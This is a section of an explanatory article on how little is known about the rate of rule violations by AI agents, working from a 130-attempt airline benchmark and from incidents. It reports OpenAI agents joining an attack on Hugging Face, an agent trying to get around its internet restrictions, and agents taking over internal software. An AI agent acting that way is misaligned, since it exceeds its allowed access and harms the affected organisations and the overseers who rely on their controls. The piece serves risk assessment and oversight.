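### Fewer broken rules, but no known rate

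The main evidence on the other side is that Rabanser and colleagues found fewer rule violations in the newest models. Customer service is work many companies want agents to do, and it would be wrong to dismiss the improvement because of one spectacular attack.

But each agent made only 130 attempts at the airline tasks. Even if an agent had broken no rules in any of them, its true rate p could be as high as the value at which such a clean record would happen one time in twenty:

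(1 − p)¹³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.3%

That would allow up to 23 violations a day at an airline with 1,000 daily requests. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, although repeated attempts at the same task provide less evidence than attempts at new ones. The airline's rules are also written down and its tasks were checked for errors, so an agent there seldom faces the frustration that preceded the worst behaviour in ExploitGym.

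Incidents can't fill this gap, because calculating a rate requires counting every occasion when a violation could have happened. Nobody has published how many times Replit's assistant respected a freeze. The Hugging Face case comes closer, since METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The 700 that joined the attack would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents or 1% of 70,000. Neither figure would apply to an agent booking flights with the normal safeguards on. The 700 agents also weren't independent, because most joined something that others had started, so in some ways they are a single event.

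The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances, but its chronology includes earlier cases. In May, an agent that couldn't open some linked files tried to get around its internet restrictions, and in late June agents took over some internal OpenAI software. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the activity on the message board, and they advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI found many of the details only when it searched old records after the attack. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active in an incident and whether particular training runs had reinforced the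 behaviour. Those findings would help people judge where else it might happen, even without knowing how often it happens.
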